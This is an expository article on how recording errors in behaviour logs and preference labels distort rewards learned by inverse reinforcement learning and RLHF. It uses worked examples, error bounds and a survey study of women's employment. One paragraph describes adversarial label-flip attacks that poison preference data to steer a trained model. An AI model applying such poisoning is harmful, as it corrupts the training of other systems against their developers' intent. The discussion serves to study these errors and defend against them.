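# Sensitivity analysis for learned reward functions when recorded behaviour contains errors

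## How rewards are learned from records, and how records go wrong

Sensitivity analysis studies how far a conclusion depends on assumptions or data that may be wrong. For learned reward functions, the conclusions are about what people want, and the data are records of what they did. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists some of the researchers who infer preferences from such records: labour economists who study how workers choose between job offers, health economists who study how physicians trade risk against benefit, and engineers who want a car to drive as expert drivers do. They cannot observe preferences directly, so they look for the preferences that would best account for a log of decisions. Some logs are very large. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of route preferences for Google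 Maps that has 360 million parameters and was learned from 110 million trips. Logs also contain mistakes, which can carry over into the inferred preferences.

### From a reward to a choice, and back

A driver passes a petrol station on the way to work and chooses whether to stop or drive on. This choice is the *action*. The *situation*, or state, is whatever bears on the choice that morning, such as the fuel left in the tank and whether the driver is late. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, showing how much the driver values it. Stopping takes ten minutes, so it gets a lower number when the driver is late, and running out of fuel on the motorway gets a very low number. A *policy* is the probability of each action in each situation, perhaps a 90% chance of stopping when the tank is nearly empty and 5% when it is half full. Driving on today leaves less fuel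 for tomorrow, so the driver also has to consider later rewards. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much those rewards count. At 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for nine tenths of the same reward today.

Reinforcement learning computes a good policy from a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) does the reverse, estimating the reward function from observed sequences of situations and actions. It requires a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how policies depend on rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) treats this model as a function that assigns one policy to each reward function.

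The simplest behavioural model has people always take the best action, and it fails on almost any real log. The same driver with the same fuel gauge stops on Monday and drives on the following Monday, and a model of perfect choice gives one of those mornings a probability of zero. Most researchers therefore assume that better actions are exponentially more likely. This is Boltzmann or logit choice:

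$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the action's total value, the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ plus the discounted value of what comes afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_{a}\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

The discount factor is $\beta$, $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ follows, and $V(s)$ is a smoothed version of the best value available in $s$. The scale $\sigma$ controls how noisy the choices are. With $\sigma=1$ and two options, the better option has a 73% chance of being chosen if its advantage is one unit, 88% if it is two and 95% if it is three. This chance approaches 100% as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero and 50% as $\sigma$ grows.

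To fit a reward, the analyst writes it with a few adjustable parameters $\theta$ (say, the cost of a lost minute on a late morning and the cost of running dry) and searches for the values that make the records most likely:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;\prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\pi_\theta(a_{it}\mid s_{it})$$

The product runs over people $i$ and occasions $t$. In the simplest version of the procedure, a computer tries a value of $\theta$, solves for $Q$, calculates the choice probabilities, multiplies together the probabilities of the recorded choices, adjusts $\theta$ and repeats. Rawat and Rust show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes lost and litres bought, the best-fitting policy produces, on average, the same discounted feature totals as the records. A recording error therefore changes the weights if it changes these totals.

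Economists arrived at the same formula separately. A *dynamic discrete choice model* describes people who choose among a few options while looking ahead, and it adds to each option a private value $\varepsilon$ that the person sees and the researcher does not. The form of IRL now prevalent instead adds a bonus for entropy, $H$, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. The two objectives are

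$$\text{discrete choice:}\;\;\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\beta^t\{r(s_t,a_t)+\varepsilon_t(a_t)\}\qquad\text{IRL:}\;\;\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\beta^t\{r(s_t,a_t)+\sigma H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\}$$

If the private values are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and scale $\sigma$, both accounts lead to the logit formula above. Kang proves the equivalence for $\sigma=1$ and points out that we cannot tell the two apart from any log of situations and actions. They explain the driver who passes the station with a low tank differently, since the economist assumes the driver had a reason missing from the log, while the entropy account treats the choice as random.

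Pairwise judgements need even less. The *Bradley–Terry model* makes the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\{-(r_i-r_j)\}},\qquad p_i=e^{r_i}$$

This is logit choice with two options and no future rewards to consider. Developers of language models use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a network to give each answer a score, again fitting by maximum likelihood, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) goes further and treats many kinds of human behaviour as logit choices from different menus. The menu for a comparison has two options, while the menu for a demonstration contains every course of action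 the person could have taken. Nobody writes that second menu down, so the analyst can get it wrong.

### Why the analyst has to name a conclusion

Logit choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so recorded choices cannot distinguish between some rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding ten points to every answer's score changes no probability. When choices are made over time, the reward can change in more ways without affecting behaviour. Suppose an accountant credits the driver each evening with a sum that depends on the fuel left in the tank, then takes it back the next morning with a day's interest to offset the discounting. The two entries cancel, so the driver behaves as before, but the reward for any single morning now looks quite different. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete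 Choice Models* that if the discount factor, the scale and the probabilities of what follows each action are held fixed, any two rewards that produce the same behaviour differ by an adjustment of this kind.

Analysts usually remove the freedom by assuming the value of some rewards, for example that the reward for driving on is zero in every situation. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong choice yields wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

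The question "is the learned reward sensitive to errors?" is therefore too vague to answer, because some of the reward's numbers can change without changing anything of substance. The analyst first has to name a *target conclusion*, the specific statement that a decision rests on, such as that lateness lowers the reward for stopping or that one answer ranks above another. Van der Laan and colleagues show that one such target, the difference in value between two policies in the same environment, is the same for every reward that fits the behaviour. A forecast of what the driver would do if the station closed generally depends on which of those rewards the normalisation selects, so anyone who reports such a forecast should report the normalisation with it.

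### Six ways for a record to be wrong

The standard definition of IRL assumes that every sequence is "perfectly observed". Arora and Doshi (2018) give this definition in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then a second in which some situations and actions go unseen or are recorded incorrectly. A *recording error* is any difference between the data and what happened, or what the decision-maker knew. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue for keeping the observation process separate from the traveller's goals and manner of choosing. Otherwise a flexible reward function can fit the recording errors, and the analyst mistakes them for the traveller's preferences.

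*Misrecorded actions* are the most obvious kind of error. For example, the driver's fuel card logs a purchase, and the analyst codes it as filling up when the driver bought coffee.

In *misrecorded situations*, the recorded action is right but the circumstances are wrong. Arora (2023), in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Observations*, gives the example of a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person. The person drops a blemished onion in the reject bin, but the camera misses the blemish, so the log shows the person throwing away a good onion. An *error model* describes such errors numerically by specifying how true values become recorded values, and at what rates. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) uses an error model that adds zero-mean random noise to each recorded state and control input, independently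 at each moment. That may suit a position sensor, but it would not suit the onion camera, whose error is a wrong category.

*Missing context* is information that the decision-maker had but the data lack. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were poor, though every decision may have been right. The data don't favour either reading, so an analyst's preference depends on whether they trust the data collection or the doctors more. The case would be different if nobody had measured blood pressure, because then the doctors would have been guessing too. Pooled records can hide context in a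 similar way. Some of Arora's sorters inspect onions one at a time and others roll many under the hand, so a log that includes both techniques mixes two sets of priorities.

*Missing stretches* are gaps in the sequence. Arora and Doshi describe a car that tries to learn how another driver behaves at a motorway merge while vehicles between them block its sensors. Gaps do the most harm when they depend on the behaviour itself, for example when the driver's logger fails only on long trips.

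*Wrong preference labels* are the equivalent for pairwise judgements, though it is less clear which of them count as recording errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common problems, including judges who favour longer answers, judges who favour fluent but false answers, and standards that drift over time. Whether these are recording errors depends on what the label is supposed to record. When a judge votes for a longer but less accurate answer, the label is a correct record of a questionable judgement if it stands for the judge's choice, but it is wrong if it stands for which answer is more accurate. Swapping the left and right answers on the screen is an error in either case.

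*Planted errors* come from someone who wants a particular result. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes them from the accidental errors of careless or inexpert annotators, and describes attacks that insert invented comparisons or flip existing ones. Some attackers choose a small set of pairs to flip in order to steer the trained model towards behaviour they want. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the effect of planted errors, because flipping one per cent of labels at random can have a very different effect from flipping one per cent picked by an adversary.

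### What is not a recording error

People also make mistakes, and an accurate record includes them. For example, the driver may forget to look at the gauge, or a judge may change their mind. The scale $\sigma$ is there partly to account for this, and Jeon and colleagues interpret its inverse as a measure of how rational the person is. The inconsistency can be large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two public datasets in which people scored answers from language models. In one dataset, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In the other, the median annotator did so on about a third of the pairs.

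A person's inconsistency and a faulty log can look identical in the data. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. If we ignore ties and assume that each participant picks their usual favourite with probability $q$ on each occasion, independently, then $q^2+(1-q)^2=0.68$. This gives $q=0.8$ and a modest Bradley–Terry score gap of about 1.4. If the participants never waver but the software records the wrong button 20% of the time, the agreement is also 68%, but the true score gap is unbounded. The second explanation is hard to believe here because web forms seldom misrecord a fifth of clicks, but the 75 comparisons provide no evidence against it.

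More data of the same kind would not reveal the error rates, so evidence about them has to come from elsewhere, such as a second interview with the same people or an audit of the sensor. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result for judges who pay limited attention and fall back on habit. For any candidate reward, some pattern of habits reproduces the observed comparison probabilities exactly.

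Sampling error arises because a log covers only some mornings and some drivers, and it shrinks as the log grows. van der Laan and colleagues supply confidence intervals for it, with a width roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sequences. The error caused by recording mistakes at a constant rate does not shrink, so a larger log with the same fault produces a narrower interval around the wrong answer.

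### Four questions

Once the analyst has named a target conclusion, a sensitivity analysis can ask four things about it.

- What happens to the conclusion if the errors follow a stated error model?
- What range of answers is possible if the analyst knows only that the errors lie within a *plausible range*, meaning the rates or sizes that outside evidence makes credible?
- How much error would it take to reverse the conclusion, which is its *tipping point*?
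- Which records matter most, in that changing or removing a few of them would change the conclusion?

The last two questions often call for a *worst-case analysis*, a search for the most damaging errors of a given size, whether or not they are likely. An analyst can compute a tipping point without estimating the true error rate, but the result is hard to interpret without a plausible range of error rates for comparison.

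## A worked example with two options and a known error rate

In this constructed example, 10,000 drivers each choose once between two routes across a city. A roadside camera records 9,704 of them on route A and 296 on route B. The city wants to know what would happen if it put a toll on A.

Nobody in the example looks ahead, and every driver has the same rewards, so the only unknown is the reward gap $g=r_A-r_B$. With $\sigma=1$, the logit formula puts the share of drivers who take A at $p=1/(1+\exp(-g))$, so the gap is

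$$g=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the camera makes no mistakes, the recorded share $q=0.9704$ is the best estimate of $p$, and the gap is $\ln(0.9704/0.0296)$, or about 3.49. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{Nq(1-q)}$, about 0.059 for $N=10{,}000$ drivers, so the 95% sampling interval is about 3.37 to 3.61.

The target conclusion is that a toll worth 4 units of reward would move most drivers to B, which is true whenever the gap is below 4. With a gap of 3.49, the toll would leave A about half a unit worse than B, and 62% of drivers would take B. The top of the interval is also well below 4, so an analyst who considered only sampling error would trust the conclusion.

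### If the camera errs at random

Now suppose that the camera enters the wrong route with probability $e$, whichever route the driver took. The records of A then come from two groups, the A drivers whom the camera got right and the B drivers whom it got wrong:

$$q=(1-e)p+e(1-p)=e+(1-2e)p$$

Solving for the true share, and then for the gap, gives

$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e},\qquad g=\ln\frac{q-e}{1-q-e}$$

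The formula for the gap subtracts $e$, here two percentage points, from both recorded shares. This barely changes the 97.04% share but removes about two thirds of the 2.96% share.

| Flip rate $e$ | True share on A | Reward gap | Share on B after the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.04% | 3.49 | 62% |
| 1% | 98% | 3.89 | 53% |
| 1.2% | 98.2% | 4.00 | 50% |
| 2% | 99% | 4.60 | 36% |
| 2.9% | 99.94% | about 7.4 | 3% |
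| 2.96% | 100% | unbounded | 0% |

If the flip rate is 2%, then 9,900 drivers took A and 100 took B. The camera recorded 198 of the A drivers on B and 2 of the B drivers on A, which produces the 9,704 and 296 in the log. About two thirds of the drivers recorded on B actually took A.

To find the tipping point, set the true share to the value at which the toll would split drivers evenly, $p^*=1/(1+\exp(-4))\approx0.982$, and solve for the flip rate:

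$$e^*=\frac{p^*-q}{2p^*-1}\approx1.2\%$$

So a camera that misreads about one record in 83 is enough to reverse the conclusion, even though the sampling interval excluded 4. The tipping point also has sampling error. Applying the same formula to the two ends of the interval for the gap gives a range of roughly 0.9% to 1.6%.

Other conclusions from the same log are much safer. Random flips at any rate below one half move the recorded share towards 50% but never past it, so they cannot overturn the finding that most drivers prefer A. Estimates of changes in the share are also fairly safe. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, recall a known result that observed effects on the probability of a choice differ from the true effects in proportion to the sum of the two misclassification rates. If 2% of choices are flipped each way, the sum is 4%, so a campaign that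 changed the choices of ten drivers in every hundred would appear to change 9.6.

Researchers in reward learning have used this correction for some time, mostly to allow for careless people rather than faulty cameras. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a judge comparing two video clips has a 10% chance of answering at random, on the grounds that people keep making some mistakes however large the difference in reward. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. Perception researchers make the same adjustment for "lapses", when a participant was not paying attention. A lapse rate of 5% caps performance at 97.5%, as *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains, and ignoring lapses can badly distort the other estimates.

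An error rate taken from another study can be wrong for the data at hand. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose 10%, and fits the rate to data instead. In the route example, a flip rate of 5% would cap the recorded share of A at 95%, but the log's share is about 97%. Ignoring sampling variation, the log rules out any random flip rate above 2.96%, but every rate from zero to 2.96% fits the 9,704 records equally well.

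With votes on many different pairs of options, an analyst can estimate the error rate from the votes themselves. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, used the same flip formula in a learned reward for crystals. From 3,504 expert votes they estimated that about 5% of the labels were reversed. They checked the estimator by reversing known fractions of a separate set of labels, from none to 20%. The method works only for flip rates below one half, because a rate of $1-e$ with all preferences reversed predicts the same votes as a rate of $e$. It also depends on the Bradley–Terry curve having the right shape, because the only evidence that a vote was flipped is its low probability under that curve.

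### If nobody knows how the errors arise

Cameras seldom fail at random. This one might misread number plates only in the rain, or only in a lane that A drivers favour. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, asked what an analyst can still learn from knowing only that at most a share $L$ of the records is wrong. They published the answer in *Econometrica* as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). If the errors may fall anywhere, which they call corrupted sampling, then

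$$q-L\;\le\;p\;\le\;q+L$$

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. The reasoning is a matter of counting. If $L$ is 2%, at most 200 records are wrong. If all 200 are A drivers entered as B, the true number on A is 9,904, and if all 200 are B drivers entered as A, it is 9,504. The gap therefore lies between about 2.95 and 4.64. No further assumption went into these limits, and without one nothing favours the middle of the range over its ends.

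The gap exceeds 4 only if at least 9,821 drivers took A, which would require at least 117 of the 296 B records to be wrong, or about 1.2% of the log. An audit could therefore be limited to the B records. If someone checks them against the original footage and finds fewer than 117 mistakes, the estimated gap stays below 4 whatever is wrong with the 9,704 A records, because correcting those could only make it smaller.

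At $L=2.96\%$ the upper limit reaches 100% and the gap has no upper bound. Horowitz and Manski call this the identification breakdown point, and for a share it is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) credits them with the first formal definition of such a point and notes that they studied only one conclusion, that the quantity of interest is not at its logical limit. A tipping point applies the same idea to whatever conclusion the decision depends on, and can occur at a much smaller $L$, as it does here.

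Horowitz and Manski also give narrower bounds for what they call contaminated sampling, in which the errors strike independently of the true choice:

$$\frac{q-L}{1-L}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-L}$$

In the route example, the camera would replace 200 randomly chosen records with arbitrary entries, leaving 9,800 good records that still represent all drivers. If the 200 bad entries are all A, the good records contain 9,504 drivers on A and 296 on B. If they are all B, the good records contain 9,704 drivers on A and 96 on B. The gap then lies between about 3.47 and 4.62. In *Skip sequencing*, Manski and Molinari (2008) describe corrupted sampling as limiting the error rate over all records together, and contaminated sampling as limiting it separately for each true answer. Under contaminated sampling, neither A drivers nor B drivers have more than a 2% chance of a wrong entry.

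The choice between these assumptions hardly matters for the toll of 4 units, because all of them put the tipping point at about 1.2%, but it matters a great deal for some other conclusions. Suppose the city proposes a toll of 3 units and the analyst concludes that most drivers would stay on A. Random flips can never reverse this conclusion, because correcting for them only widens the gap. An error rate of 1.8% reverses it under corrupted sampling, compared with 38% under contaminated sampling. These two rates describe the same errors, since about 178 B drivers entered as A would be 1.8% of all records but 38% of the drivers who really took B. A tipping point is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states what it is a percentage of.

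Manski and Molinari give a real case with a similar spread. In a 1990 survey of older men, 7.3% of respondents reported needing help with bathing or showering. If up to 25% of answers could be wrong, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 32.3% under corrupted sampling. Under contaminated sampling it could be at most 9.7%, because that model assumes that errors are not concentrated among the men who need help. The survey's totals cannot show whether they are, because that depends on how people answer such questions.

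Horowitz and Manski argue that without a limit on the error rate, nobody can tell how far a single estimate might be from the truth. They are replying to analysts who would rather report a single estimate than a range, because a range requires them to commit to a value of $L$. The argument seems right, but the analyst still has to find a defensible limit.

### Near certainty and near indifference

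When almost everyone chooses A, a small error rate can greatly change the size of the reward gap, but only a very large one can change its sign. Near an even split, errors barely affect the size, but they can reverse the sign if they run mostly in one direction.

The slope of the logit formula explains the difference in size. A one-percentage-point change in the share moves the gap by $0.01/\{p(1-p)\}$, which is about 0.35 units at the recorded share of 97.04% and 0.04 units at 50%. The distortion can also affect comparisons that nobody made. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three options in a Bradley–Terry model, where two comparisons determine the third. If people prefer the first option to the second 99% of the time, and the second to the third 2% of the time, the model predicts that 67% prefer the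 first to the third. If the 99% falls to 98%, the prediction drops to 50%.

Errors also distort results for rare groups, because a few misclassified members of a large group can outnumber the real members of a small one. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner examined a claim, based on a large American election survey, that some non-citizens vote. In their example, the sample has 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens. If one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong box, about 19 citizens will be recorded as non-citizens, and at a turnout of 70% about 13 of them will look like non-citizen voters. In the real survey panel, 20 people reported being citizens in 2010 and non-citizens in 2012, and three of them had voted in 2010. None of the 85 people who reported being non-citizens both times had voted in 2010. Ansolabehere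 and colleagues conclude that the true rate of non-citizen voting is probably zero. Their evidence shows that misclassification could explain the original finding, but zero out of 85 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%.

The opposite case arises in another constructed city, where 5,050 of 10,000 drivers take A. The camera records 2% of the A drivers as B and never records a B driver as A. This moves 101 drivers, leaving 4,949 on A in the log. The true gap is $+0.020$ and the inferred gap is $-0.020$, so the analyst concludes that drivers slightly prefer B. If the camera had flipped 2% of records in both directions, the expected count on A would have been 5,048 and the inferred gap would have stayed positive. One-sided errors need a rate of only about 1% to reverse the sign, so an analyst with a close result needs to know the direction of the errors as well as their rate.

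### Why a larger log does not help

With 10,000 drivers, the sampling interval around $-0.020$ runs from about $-0.06$ to $0.02$, so a careful analyst would not claim to know the sign. With a million drivers and the same faulty camera, the interval runs from about $-0.024$ to $-0.016$, and the analyst would confidently but wrongly report a preference for B.

With a hundred times as many drivers, the sampling error in the first city would fall from about ±0.33 percentage points to about ±0.03, but corruption of up to 2% would still add two points.

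Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, make this argument about opinion polls, where the missing information is the views of people who don't respond. They cite a poll of 1,532 American voters with a response rate of about 1.4%. Its published margin of error is 2.8 points, which assumes that non-response causes no error. Their formula for the total margin assumes nothing about the people who didn't respond, and it gives about 49 points, almost none of it from sampling. Few pollsters know that little about non-respondents, and Dominitz and Manski also show how partial knowledge narrows the margin.

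Where researchers have an outside benchmark, the intervals often turn out to be too narrow. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for COVID-19 vaccination among adults under 60. In 29 of them, the difference was larger than sampling error could explain, and the median error was 9.8 points. These errors come from unrepresentative samples as well as wrong answers, so they are not estimates of a flip rate.

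The Horowitz and Manski bounds are still used for decisions of this kind. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies them to a choice between two medical treatments when some of the trial's outcomes are unusable. The contamination rates have to come from outside the trial, for example from experts or from validation of past trials. The width of the range of possible treatment effects is then the sum of the two treatments' contamination rates, however many patients enrol.

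## Misreported employment in a survey of married women

Each driver in the route example appeared in the log once, but a survey may follow the same people for years. One wrong answer can then make a person seem to change behaviour twice, first when the wrong answer is recorded and again when correct answers resume. Keane and Sauer (2009), in *Classification Error in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that a small amount of such error was enough to reverse a published conclusion about married women's decisions to work.

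The conclusion came from Hyslop's *State Dependence, Serial Correlation and Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Labor Force Participation* (1999). The data cover 12,684 person-years for 1,812 women in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), an American survey that interviewed the same families every year. The women were 18 to 60 years old in 1980, stayed married from 1979 to 1985 and had husbands who worked in each of those years. Keane and Sauer obtained the data file from Hyslop and used it unchanged. A woman counts as working in a given year if she reports both paid hours and earnings, and on average about 70% did.

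Women in these records tend to keep the same employment status from year to year. Of those who worked in one year, 91% worked the next year, and of those who did not work, 78% again did not work the next year. Economists distinguish several possible reasons for this persistence. Some women may have a lasting taste for work, or lasting skills that make it financially worthwhile (*unobserved heterogeneity*). Temporary circumstances, such as illness in the family, may take a few years to fade (*serial correlation*). Working may also make it easier to work again, through habit or experience (*state dependence*).

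### The decision rule and the target conclusion

In the fullest version of the model, woman $i$ works in year $t$, written $h_{it}=1$, if

$$X_{it}b+\gamma h_{i,t-1}+\alpha_i+\varepsilon_{it}>0$$

Here $X_{it}$ holds her observed circumstances, including the number of children in three age bands, her husband's earnings, her age and her education, and $b$ holds their weights. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures state dependence. The term $\alpha_i$ combines her lasting taste for work with her lasting skill, and $\varepsilon_{it}=\rho\,\varepsilon_{i,t-1}+v_{it}$ is a temporary influence, a fraction $\rho$ of which carries over to the next year. The random parts follow normal distributions, so this is a *probit* model, which is similar to logit.

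The left-hand side represents the net value of working, which is the difference in total value $Q$ between working and not working. It combines this year's reward with the effect of a year's work on later years, and it also includes the wage. The model can therefore describe who works and how that varies with children, but it does not recover a reward function. It could not reliably forecast the effect of a reform that changes the future value of today's work, such as a new pension rule.

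The model also allows lasting taste to depend on family circumstances:

$$\alpha_i=\sum_t Z_{it}\delta_t+\eta_i$$

$Z_{it}$ contains the circumstances that vary over time, and $\eta_i$ is the lasting difference that remains. The target conclusion is that every $\delta_t$ is zero, which would mean that fertility and the husband's income are *exogenous*, or unrelated to a woman's lasting taste for work. For income, the test covers only the yearly variation in the husband's earnings. His average earnings are a single number for each woman, so the model cannot separate their link with her taste from their direct effect on her decision.

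Suppose a government wants to predict the effect of cheaper childcare, and mothers of small children work less than other women. If fertility is unrelated to taste for work, the gap shows how much small children reduce work. If women with less taste for work have more children, part of the gap would remain however cheap childcare became. The source of persistence in employment also matters, as Keane and Sauer point out in an earlier draft, *Implications of Classification Error for the Dynamics of Female Labor Supply* (2007). For instance, a one-year wage subsidy is much more likely to raise employment in later years if working now itself makes later work more likely. *Work Choices of Married Women*, a study from the Australian government's Productivity Commission, found no such effect (state dependence) and attributed the persistence to unobserved individual characteristics.

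Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that women with a stronger taste for work, or greater skill, have fewer children. Hyslop also rejected the hypothesis that fertility is exogenous when the model ignored serial correlation and state dependence, but could no longer reject it once the model included them. Failing to reject exogeneity is weaker than finding evidence for it, but the result was still surprising and removed a reason for modelling fertility and work together.

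### Adding false reports to the model

Keane and Sauer kept this decision rule and added an error model. If $h_{it}$ is what the woman did and $h^*_{it}$ is what the survey recorded, then

$$\Pr(h^*_{it}=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\{-(c_0+c_1h_{it}+c_2h^*_{i,t-1})\}}$$

The report depends on the true status through $c_1$. It also depends on the previous report, through $c_2$, because someone who misreports one year may do so again the next.

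To see how an analyst can estimate error rates without knowing who misreported, take a simpler model with no memory. Let $\pi_{01}$ be the chance that a year without work appears as a year of work, and $\pi_{10}$ the chance of the reverse. Then

$$\Pr(\text{reports work})=\pi_{01}+(1-\pi_{01}-\pi_{10})\Pr(\text{works})$$

which extends the flip-rate formula to two unequal rates. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, explains a result from earlier work with Abrevaya and Scott-Morton: maximum likelihood can recover both rates along with the weights, provided that $\pi_{01}+\pi_{10}<1$. This is the two-rate version of the requirement that a flip rate stay below one half. Much of the evidence for the rates comes from women whose circumstances make work almost certain or almost impossible but who give the unexpected answer. As with the expert votes on crystals, the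 estimates therefore depend on the curve having the right shape.

False reports complicate the estimation, because the decision rule needs to know whether a woman really worked last year and the survey no longer settles that. Keane and Sauer handle this by simulation. For a trial set of parameters, a computer uses the decision rule to generate $M=1{,}500$ complete work histories. It then calculates how likely the woman's recorded answers would be if each simulated history $h^{(m)}$ were the true one, and takes the average:

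$$\hat L_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_t\Pr\!\left(h^*_{it}\mid h^{(m)}_{it},h^*_{i,t-1}\right)$$

The method searches over all the parameters for the values that make the whole sample's answers most likely, so it estimates the error rates and the decision rule together. It must allow for some error, because otherwise a simulated history that differed from the answers in a single year would contribute nothing to the average.

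Hyslop had used a different simulation method, so a change in the results might have come from the method instead of the errors. Keane and Sauer therefore first ran their own method with both error rates fixed at 0.25%, and largely reproduced the original results. In the model with serial correlation but no state dependence, lasting differences accounted for 58% of the unexplained variance, compared with 55% in the original, and none of the tests rejected exogeneity. The results matched less closely in the fullest model, where the serial correlation moved from $-0.21$ to $-0.14$ and the four test statistics roughly doubled, though none came near the level needed to reject. Even error rates of 0.25% might have caused these shifts, but so might simulation noise. Because the data, the decision rule and the method stay fixed after this point, any further large change comes from the error model.

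### How the results changed

When the error rates were fitted to the data, every test rejected exogeneity. The table compares Hyslop's estimates with those of Keane and Sauer for the error model without memory ($c_2=0$). The "lasting share" is the fraction of the unexplained variance that comes from permanent differences between women.

| Sources of persistence in the model | Lasting share, errors ignored | Lasting share, errors modelled | Serial correlation $\rho$, ignored → modelled | Tests rejecting exogeneity, ignored → modelled |
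|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences only | 80% | 94% | not in model | 3 of 4 → 4 of 4 |
| Plus serial correlation | 55% | 83% | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0 of 4 → 4 of 4 |
| Plus state dependence | 49% | 78% | −0.21 → 0.62 | 0 of 4 → 4 of 4 |

When the fullest model allowed for reporting errors, the test statistic for children under three rose from 3.4 to 39.8, where about 15.5 is enough to reject at the 5% level. The coefficient for state dependence fell from 1.04 to 0.73. Allowing for errors also made the model fit the answers significantly better.

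Other conclusions from the same data changed little. In the model with serial correlation, the weight on each child under three went from $-0.27$ to $-0.31$, and the weight on the husband's average earnings went from $-0.33$ to $-0.35$. These errors would therefore have had little effect on the conclusion that small children reduce the net value of working.

The reversal occurs because false reports create false transitions. In the model with serial correlation, Keane and Sauer estimate that 6.6% of years without work are recorded as years of work, and 0.5% of working years are recorded as years without. At the 6.6% rate, a woman who did no paid work for seven years would have a 38% chance of at least one recorded year of work. If an analyst takes such a record at face value, she seems to have entered a job and left it, and her taste for work looks less permanent than it is. Across the sample,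 the model attributes much of the lasting difference between women to something temporary, which makes a link between those lasting differences and fertility hard to detect.

False transitions probably also explain the odd negative value of $\rho$. Of the women recorded as working one year and not the next, 40% were working again in the third year, whereas only 22% of all recorded non-workers started work in the following year. A single false report produces this kind of one-year gap. A model without misreporting can fit such gaps with a negative $\rho$, which means that an unfavourable year tends to be followed by a favourable one.

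Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, had already found many false transitions in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey that provides the American unemployment rate. The raw data for 1977 to 1982 showed an average of 12.6 million moves a month between employment, unemployment and being outside the labour force. Correcting for misreporting reduced the average to 5.2 million.

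### Checking the error rates against re-interviews

Re-interviews can provide an outside check on the error rates in the PSID model. The Census Bureau re-interviews some CPS households about a week after the first interview and asks about the same week that the first interview covered. For most of these households, the second interviewer can see the first answers and tries to find out which answer is right when the two disagree. Poterba and Summers analysed 25,314 re-interviews from the first half of 1981.

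Keane and Sauer use two misreporting rates from that work as a plausible range. They report that 4.0% of unemployed people appear as employed and 1.5% of employed people appear as not working. Their own estimates across the three models are 6.4% to 8.1% for years without work and 0.5% to 1.5% for working years, which they consider roughly similar to the earlier rates.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because the 4.0% and 1.5% come from households where the interviewer could see the earlier answers. The two interviews disagreed for about 3% of people in that group, but for more than 5% in a smaller group whose interviewers could not see them. Poterba and Summers suspect that some interviewers copied the first answer to save work. They used both groups to calculate their own rates, and found that the survey recorded 2.3% of employed people as not working.

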